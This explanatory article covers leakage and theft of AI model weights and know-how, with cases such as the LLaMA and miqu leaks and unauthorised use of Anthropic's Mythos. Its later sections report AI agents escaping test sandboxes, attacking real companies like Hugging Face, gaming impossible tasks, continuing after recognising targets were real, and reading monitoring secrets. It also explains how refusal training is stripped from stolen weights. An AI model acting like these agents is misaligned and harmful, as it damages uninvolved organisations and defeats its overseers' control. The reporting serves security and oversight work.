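# Leakage and theft of advanced AI systems through weak security, insiders and espionage

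## What can leak from an AI developer?

An AI system leaks when a trained model, access to it, or the knowledge behind it gets out of the organisation that developed it without that organisation deciding to release it. Theft is deliberately taking a model or that knowledge without any right to it. Both are information security problems, and most of what companies know about guarding customer records or source code applies to them. But AI models differ from customer records in how much they cost to make and what a stranger could do with them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

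Many developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, keep the models on their own or rented computers and sell access over the internet. Others, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published models for anyone to download. Only the know-how behind these open-weight models can still leak, so this section mainly covers models that developers intend to keep private.

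### Weights, and where the copies are

A thief would most want a model's weights, which are stored as a very large file of numbers. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on a modified sum. Training slowly adjusts these weights, over billions or trillions of examples, until the network's output improves. The code that runs the finished network is short by comparison, and the weights account for almost all of the difference between a capable model and a useless one.

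*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, starts from the fact that someone who has a frontier model's weights can use the model without the computing power, training data and methods needed to train it. They still need hardware to run it on, and they need to know its architecture, the layout of the network, which they may be able to infer from the weights file. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer portable drive.

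A model's weights always exist in more than one copy. The first and longest stage of training runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the software regularly saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy the run. Each checkpoint contains the complete model, though its training is unfinished. Researchers then load copies to fine-tune, which means training the model further on narrower material. Once the model is in service, the servers that answer users must also hold the weights. RAND counted five settings that need protection: training, research, the developer's own internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

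Cloud companies also hold copies. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. According to *Data protection*, a page of Bedrock's documentation, Amazon keeps one deployment account per developer in each region where Bedrock operates. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in those accounts, which Amazon's staff run and the developer cannot enter. This prevents the developer from seeing customers' prompts, but it also means the developer depends on Amazon to keep those copies safe.

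Forgotten copies of a model's weights may be the least protected. RAND listed such copies among the routes to theft, including backups, checkpoints left over from training, and duplicates that a researcher made for an afternoon and never deleted. Encryption helps because a thief can't use an encrypted file without its key, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described a design for "confidential inference", which decrypts the weights inside a sealed part of the hardware, with debugging functions disabled and a signed proof that only the expected code is running. This design protects the weights while the model is answering. Anthropic's paper treats insecure backups as a separate problem, and the remedy for those is to find every copy and delete most of them.

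### What makes a model an agent

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or visit a website. Developers enable it to do such things by adding software, known as scaffolding, that runs any commands in the model's output and feeds the results back in. For example, if a user asks why a program crashes, the model writes a command to run the program, the scaffolding runs it and returns the error message, and the model writes the next command. This loop, combined with tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, turns the model into an agent that can work through a long task with little human direction.

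When an AI agent runs commands on another machine, the model's weights usually stay on the developer's servers. An agent can therefore escape its intended environment without its weights leaving those servers, and a thief can steal the weights of a model that has never had access to tools.

### Four kinds of loss

Suppose an engineer copies a model to an online storage folder so that she can work from home, and accidentally makes the folder public. If two strangers download the model over the weekend, her company can close the folder, but it cannot delete their copies or find out how many more they have made. Bengio and colleagues described the same difficulty with models that developers publish on purpose. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. Like a copied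 song, a copied model works without the original and is easy to duplicate. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly.

Unauthorised access to a model is a less serious loss than theft of its weights, because the developer can cut it off. Suppose a contractor's password for an unreleased model is posted in a chat group, and the group's members question the model for two weeks before the company notices. Cancelling the password stops the use at once, but the members keep the answers they have collected. With enough answers, they could train their own model to imitate the original. Bengio and colleagues identified this technique, called distillation, as a way for abilities to spread even from closed models.

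Know-how can leak through conversation alone. A researcher at a dinner might tell a friend from a rival company how her team now orders its training data, and the friend's team could try it the following week. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defined such insights as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It found that insights are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Far more staff need to know a training method than need to read the raw weights. A valuable idea may also be short, and experts at the study's workshop said that some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call.

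A stolen weight file gives the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model he trains from then on, provided he has the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before publication would not have gained a model, but could have made each of his own models much more usable. A developer cannot take back a leaked insight, although its value often fades as other teams make the same discovery. The advantage can last for weeks or years, depending on the insight.

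In the last kind of loss, an AI agent causes the leak without any outsider's involvement. For example, a developer might set an agent a programming task on an isolated test machine. If somebody forgot to close a connection to a download server, the agent could use it to reach a public website, open an account and post a file. The operator can halt the agent and delete the account, but that may not undo the damage, because a stranger may already have read the file or the agent may have altered records on someone else's computer. If the file held the weights, there is no remedy, as in the engineer's case. Developers reduce the risk by sandboxing the agent, which means cutting it off from the outside world, but Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a sandboxed agent cannot do tasks that require contact with that world.

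Real cases will often mix these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that whoever holds the weights can learn something from them about the methods that produced them. A theft of weights is therefore also, to some degree, a theft of know-how.

### Which safeguards go with the file

Commercial models used over the internet have two sets of safeguards, which are hard for users to tell apart. One set consists of software and staff separate from the model. Filters check questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Monitoring systems look for patterns of misuse across many conversations, and the company closes the accounts of people who break its rules. These safeguards run on the developer's machines, so a stolen copy of the model comes without them. If a thief runs the copy on his own hardware, the developer can't see what he asks or cut off his access. Even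 when filters come packaged with a model, they are easy to remove. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, warned that direct access to the weights lets people strip out content filters, blocklists and prompt shields.

The developer also loses the ability to repair a stolen model. When researchers find a new way to trick a hosted model into giving dangerous answers, the company can update the model for every user at once. That update doesn't reach the stolen copy, and the thief has no reason to fix a weakness he finds useful.

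The other set of safeguards is in the weights themselves. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, largely by rewarding refusals and penalising compliance. This changes the same numbers that hold the model's abilities, so a stolen copy of the weights includes the refusal training. But anyone who can run the weights can also train them further, which can remove the refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper on defences against this, found that small open-weight models complied with most of the harmful requests in its tests after a standard method of further training. Refusals also weaken as a side effect when someone adapts a model to a specialist field, a problem that *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tries to fix. The methods in both papers are for owners who want their model to stay safe, and a thief has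 no reason to use them.

A more robust method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the ability. Bengio and colleagues cited research in which this prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But the model may lose useful abilities too, and filtering so much text is expensive and prone to error. Developers commonly rely on refusals and filters, and for their models Bengio and colleagues seem right that a stolen closed model would pose much the same risks as a published one, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". A company that plans to publish a model can at least test it with publication in mind and hold it back if the results are bad.

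### Carelessness and espionage

An ordinary data breach can involve both an accident, which calls for better habits, and an attack, which calls for better defences. RAND's list of ways someone might steal weights includes configuration errors, such as leaving a database open to the internet. In 2017 attackers took over nearly 23,000 databases of one popular type, which a common settings mistake had left without a password, and demanded ransom for them. In another of RAND's examples, someone stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept copies of personal records. The missing passwords and the copies on the laptop made these crimes much easier.

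Spies with large budgets also take the easy way in. *Amazon Threat Intelligence identifies Russian cyber threat group targeting Western critical infrastructure* (AWS, 2025) describes a years-long campaign in which the attackers came to rely less on software flaws and mainly on what appeared to be wrongly configured devices at the edge of customers' networks, where a company's own system meets the internet. They could still steal passwords this way, at less expense and with less risk of exposure. Amazon attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Amazon Warns Russian GRU Hackers Target Western Firms via Edge Devices*. The targets were critical infrastructure, such as the systems power companies run, and the account mentions no AI developer, so it is evidence only of how a state service prefers to work.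 But there is little reason to think that the same service would ignore an unsecured folder because it contained an AI model.

The difference between a leak and a theft matters more after a model has gotten out. If someone posts the model on a public site, many people soon have copies, and the developer knows within days. A spy keeps the copy secret, so the developer may never find out. Some cases fall in between. If an engineer leaves a model in a public folder, the logs might show two downloads from unfamiliar addresses, and the developer can't tell whether students or an intelligence service made them.

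The EU's AI Act treats accidents and theft together. Under Recital 115, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk should take accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft into account in their cybersecurity. The recital also suggests securing algorithms, servers and data sets along with the model weights.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) had made a similar choice. It divides the dangers of AI into malicious use, competitive races, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and it places theft under organisational risks rather than malicious use. In the same category as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, it warns that AIs "could be accidentally leaked to the public or stolen by malicious actors". This treats theft as partly a failure of the organisation that was robbed. The paper therefore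 recommends outside security audits, careful screening of staff and, in time, protection that equals or exceeds that of the best government agencies, because the attackers may be states.

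## Which AI models have already leaked?

The public record mostly fits the view that leaks are organisational failures. Few of the known cases took much technical skill, and several began with a wrong setting or someone who already had authorised access. In two cases, outsiders permanently obtained a model's weights. In the others, they got documents, source code, internal discussions or temporary use of a model, but no leak of weights has been reported.

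### LLaMA and miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA. It offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the models through BitTorrent. Downloaders on BitTorrent pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but by then the models had spread widely.

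Within days a programmer had released software that could run the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had weighed the risk of misuse before distributing the models. Meta still published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download in July.

The other leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model named "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French developer Mistral offered only as an online service. On some tests it scored close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of the company's early customers had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further.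 Mensch added that it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer identify whose copy was leaked.

These two cases are the basis for RAND's count of one, and arguably two, leading models that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND cited press reports on both and did not say which it considered doubtful. Either could be doubted, because RAND was counting only the most capable models of their time. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than LLaMA, less than two weeks after the LLaMA link appeared, and Mistral's model was already old when it leaked.

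The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025. Its finding differs from RAND's because RAND counted models that had got out by any route. Meta and Mistral had each deliberately given the weights to outsiders, and the best explanation of both leaks is that a recipient then broke the terms. Nobody is known to have broken into either company. The leaks could still be called theft, because whoever posted the files had no right to publish them. But they are evidence of the danger of handing out copies, and offer little evidence about how safe weights are on a developer's own servers.

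### The intrusion at OpenAI

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models, so the company lost know-how but no weights. Outsiders cannot judge how valuable the discussions were because nobody has published them.

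OpenAI's executives told their staff and board about the intrusion in April 2023. They did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other foreign powers. The public learned of the intrusion more than a year after it happened, and only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

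### Published by mistake

Anthropic leaked material about its own products twice in the spring of 2026, both times without an attacker. The first leak revealed Claude Mythos, an unannounced model. Fortune broke the news in March after a security lapse left details of the model in a publicly accessible database, according to the magazine's later article *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The small technology site Doolpa, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Model Revealed in Major Data Leak* (2026), put the number of exposed files at around 3,000 and attributed the leak to a wrong setting in the system that managed Anthropic's blog. The files included draft announcements, test results and internal warnings about the model's skill at hacking.

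Nobody could run Mythos with these files, but rivals and would-be thieves could learn from them that Anthropic had a model worth stealing, and roughly what it could do, before the company chose to disclose this.

A few days later, on 31 March, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming agent, and accidentally included a debugging file called a source map. Software companies usually publish such programs in a compressed form that people can hardly read. With the source map, anyone could turn the compressed program back into the original code, about half a million lines. An outside security researcher noticed and posted about it, and copies spread across the code-sharing site GitHub faster than Anthropic could get them taken down. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the file had exposed no customer data or passwords.

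The code was only the scaffolding, so anyone who copied it still had to pay Anthropic or another developer for a model to use with it. Competitors did get a close look at how a successful agent divides up its work, uses its tools and keeps track of a long task, which they could apply to their own agents.

### Strangers using Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company judged the model too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations to test and repair their own systems. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

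The group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord. They looked for information about unreleased models, using bots that searched GitHub, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic. The group used this person's credentials and worked out the model's likely location online, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Ram Varadarajan, the head of a security company, told SiliconANGLE that the breach had required only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

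The guess relied on an earlier theft from Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models and handles data for several developers. Hackers had broken into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software tool it used, which other hackers had already tampered with. They allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The stolen data apparently showed how Anthropic named and placed its earlier models, which helped the group find the new one, but the group still needed the contractor's credentials to use it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces this chain of events, but goes a little too far in concluding that the breach at Mercor caused the one at Anthropic.

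Bloomberg's source said the group only wanted to play with new models and had given Mythos harmless tasks such as building websites. The reporters saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access but weaker evidence of what it did with the model. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment (the systems an outside supplier uses for its work) and had no sign that the activity had spread to its own systems.

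In August Anthropic published a Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers of its models, which described how contractors had used Mythos Preview without authorisation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic confirmed after an outside tip in April that a few workers at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model over the internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, reports that the flaw was in a data-collection platform and that the access took place in the vendor environment. The two incidents have much in common, but the accounts differ on some points.

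| | Bloomberg's story, April 2026 | Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | A private Discord group, including one worker at a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Way in | The worker's credentials and a guess at the model's location | An API key, obtained through a flaw in a platform |
| Setting | A vendor's environment | A vendor's environment |
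| Duration | From the day of the announcement until at least the day of the story, two weeks later | Roughly two weeks for Mythos Preview, and several weeks for the route as a whole |
| Other models | Other unreleased models, according to the source | Models outside the contractors' assigned work |
| Discovery | A source approached or spoke to Bloomberg | Anthropic received an outside tip |

Bloomberg's story and the Risk Report probably describe the same event. It would be a considerable coincidence if contractors' access had let outsiders or unauthorised workers use the same restricted model twice in one month, for about the same length of time. A journalist's request for comment could easily be the "outside tip", and a reporter's source might loosely describe an API key as credentials. But neither The Next Web nor rud.is connects the contractors to Bloomberg's story, and the accounts differ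 on who got in. Either the Risk Report, as both sites summarise it, leaves out the Discord group, most of whom were not contractors, or there were two events and Anthropic's vendors failed twice.

Anthropic contained the access described in the Risk Report within 90 minutes of learning about it, and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data, or entered the company's main networks. But the contractors had already had access to the model for two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic checked the logs and considered the risk low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) agreed that use for weapons was unlikely, and worried more that someone had collected the model's answers for distillation.

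### A break-in by invitation

In October 2026 outsiders got further into Anthropic itself. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), used AI agents to look for security flaws under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding and reporting them. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays the Washington Post's account of Cathedral's draft report, in which the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to access meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The agents used flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other firms. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days attacking the company's own software and failed.

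A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), gives more of Anthropic's reply. The company said that the researchers had not accessed model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that staff cut off the access that day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum.

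Both companies had an interest in their own version of events, and Cathedral sells security tools. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem, one common wherever outside applications connect to a company's systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Some of the Slack messages were about advanced AI models. As in the intrusion at OpenAI, the intruders reached a place where employees talk about their work but were far from the model weights.

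### Would the public hear of a theft?

The finding by Bengio and colleagues covers confirmed and public cases up to the end of 2025. A theft could have happened without being confirmed or made public, so how reassuring the finding is depends on how likely a theft would have been to become known.

Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that somebody has stolen the weights of a frontier model at 20 per cent. Hearing of no theft should lower her estimate to about 2 per cent if nine in ten such thefts would become public, but only to about 18 per cent if one in ten would. If *p* is her first estimate and *d* is the chance that a theft becomes public, her estimate after hearing of no theft is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

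The value of *d* depends on the thief. It is close to one for a person who posts the weights on a public site, as happened with LLaMA and miqu, so it is fair to conclude that such leaks of leading models have been rare. It could be very low for an intelligence service that copies a model and uses it privately, because somebody outside the company revealed nearly all the known cases, and a spy would not help a company in this way. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu published them, a researcher noticed the Claude Code file, and an outside tip alerted Anthropic to its contractors. Cathedral is a partial exception, because Anthropic's monitoring had caught part of what it did, but Cathedral had always meant to report itself.

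Anthropic's Risk Report also describes a fault that was hard to detect. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting on the platforms where people rate the company's models switched off both the filters against biological weapons and the record of what those filters would have caught. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. When Anthropic searched the old transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded, as The Next Web quotes it, that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In another incident, according to rud.is, staff discovered that agents were running without monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Someone who only copied a file would not have caused that disruption and might have gone unnoticed.

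Even a company that discovers a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the breach of its forum. Its executives decided not to go public partly because no customer data had been stolen, and a theft of weights might not involve customer data either. A developer that disclosed such a theft would alarm its investors and attract other attackers. It may also have legitimate reasons to wait, such as an ongoing police investigation.

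Some security specialists assume that theft has already happened. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got access to Mythos, China already had it too. He estimated that thousands of people at the selected companies could probably use the model, which made a leak close to inevitable. His argument about access is reasonable, but it is not evidence that China had used Mythos, let alone that it held the weights.

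The lack of public reports may also mean that few thefts have happened. Stealing weights has been difficult, and a foreign developer could more cheaply distil an American model through false accounts or download an open-weight model. According to rud.is, Anthropic argues that theft will become relatively more attractive as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder. If so, thefts may have been rare up to 2025 mainly because few attackers needed to attempt them.

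## How have AI agents got out of test environments?

People caused nearly all the leaks described so far, by posting a file, sharing a password or packaging a release badly. In 2026, during tests at several organisations, AI agents broke into the computers of companies that had nothing to do with the tests. No developer has reported that model weights were leaked in these incidents.

Most of these cases began in a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can hack. Developers run these tests to find out what safeguards a model needs. They switch off the filters that normally block hacking so they can see what the model can do, which leaves the sandbox as the main barrier between the agent and real targets.

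### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent model, meant only for internal research, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software through a shared internal service. They got online by exploiting a zero-day (a flaw unknown to those who could fix it) in that service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of its servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

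The sandboxes should also have kept the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through the shared service, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a colleague from Redwood Research. The counts are approximate because METR used data that OpenAI supplied and relied heavily on AI agents to read it.

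Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. When the agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they expected an automatic grader to check whether they had found their answers in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90 per cent of those already active on the message board quickly joined in.

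Training had encouraged this behaviour. When a tool was missing or broken, the research model sometimes completed its task by probing the system around it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this probing became more common as training went on.

Staff saw signs of trouble for almost two months before they understood them:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
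|---|---|---|
| 26 May or thereabouts | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders responsible for incidents still did not know how significant this was in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
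| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged agents' activity inside OpenAI's own research systems | They stopped the test and began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

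OpenAI stopped the test, and by 23 July it had shut down the research model's whole family and locked away the weights. It missed one little-used checkpoint, which staff found and shut down six days later. It also put risky tests behind two separate layers of network isolation and expanded the automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. Staff who receive an alert are now expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate was made with hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

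### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

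In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It broke into the real company's systems, copied credentials and got into a database of customer or other working data. It eventually recognised that the company was real, but carried on. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

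The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing suggested the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. Casar (2026) also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and whose job it was to read them.

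Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic changed its explanation as well as its count. In July it had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). By this account, Claude attacked real companies because it had been misled into thinking they were part of the exercise. In September the company admitted that it had relied too much on Claude's own written reasoning. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.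 The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept going in most reruns.

Meta has disclosed a similar case, in which one or more of its models reached a real organisation during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. eWeek treats the case as a sign that the problem is industry-wide.

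### Internet access on purpose

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet with the safeguards against hacking switched off, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model then took a series of unauthorised actions. The institute reported the incident on 4 August.

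The connection was part of this test's design, so no sandbox failed. The mistake was to trust that the model would stay within its task, or that someone would stop it in time if it did not. Closing the open connection would have prevented Anthropic's own incidents, but that would not work for a test that needs the internet. When outside evaluators plan such a test of an unreleased model, Anthropic now works with them to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model goes beyond its task.

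### The pauses

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It later restarted them with a monitor. If an agent tries to escape, the monitor blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners who test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual safeguards must now verify that the sandbox is sealed and that the task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("you have no internet access"), which can be false. Anthropic follows the same rules in its own hacking tests, which now run without internet access by default.

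Anthropic also paused some of its training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), published in early September. Most of it had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk tasks stayed paused until staff could review them by hand. Anthropic suspected that the incidents were partly caused by flawed training tasks, which a model can pass only, or most easily, by cheating. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, which Anthropic's released models did not do to the same degree.

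OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, less than a month after publishing its plan to prevent one. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model found a gap in the network filters of a restricted training environment, and OpenAI's kill switch failed. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and during the pause it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

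OpenAI now trains and tests its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company also built, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, not counting the time needed to notice a problem and recognise it as serious. If the system breaks down, the models stop too. The system would have shortened the July attack only if someone had decided to use it, and on 27 June the staff on call looked at the evidence and let the test continue.

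### Why the weights stayed behind

Only an agent's commands run in the sandbox, while the model and its weights stay on separate servers. Under Anthropic's new rules, the link to the model should be the only connection out of a sandbox. An agent that escapes can therefore run commands in a new place, but it still depends on its developer's servers for every further step. The July attack illustrates this dependence, because activity against Hugging Face fell sharply when a large group of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. METR could not establish why the runs ended. The software the agents had left on other people's machines consisted of ordinary programs, without a model to direct them.

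For a model to run outside its developer's control, an agent would have to reach the weights, obtain any keys that protect them, and copy terabytes of data out of the company without setting off an alarm. It would also need enough suitable chips to run the copy, either paid for or poorly secured by their owner. The copy would then have to keep running after the developer found out. A human accomplice could help with any of these steps, and someone who had stolen the weights could start the model themselves.

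The agents in the known cases got, at most, part of the way to the first step. On 19 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took control of part of the company's research infrastructure. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's account describes no attempt to copy weights, but the company explicitly ruled out only effects on customer data, its products and their availability. METR's investigation did not cover how far the agents had got into OpenAI's systems. Anthropic said that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents the company reported in July, and that the tests ran on equipment with no access to its sensitive systems. According to Casar, Anthropic had not answered a broader question about which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

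Mythos 5 also had trouble paying for things. It needed a phone number to open an email account, but tried several ways to buy one and failed. It eventually found a free email service that didn't require a number. A model that can't buy a phone number would struggle to rent the machines it needs to run on, although it might be able to get both with stolen passwords.

There is no publicly known case of an agent copying its own weights out and a model then running beyond its developer's control. As with thefts by spies, the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an escape could go undetected. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one agent's intrusion, even though that agent was not trying to hide.

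### Faulty settings or capable agents?

On one view, these were ordinary security failures that happened to involve AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* takes this view of Anthropic's four cases: "The cause was not a model deciding to break out." All four tests came from the same partner, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. At OpenAI, the agents shared a password, many had been given impossible tasks, and staff let the test continue after a warning. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when run with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. A company can fix all of these problems without a breakthrough in AI safety.

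The corrections have not held for long. OpenAI brought its rebuilt software service online on 6 July, and agents had reached the internet through it again by 8 July. In a separate test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions said to post them on the public site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and posted them there. After the September escape, the company had its strongest models attack the new containment. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents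 improve.

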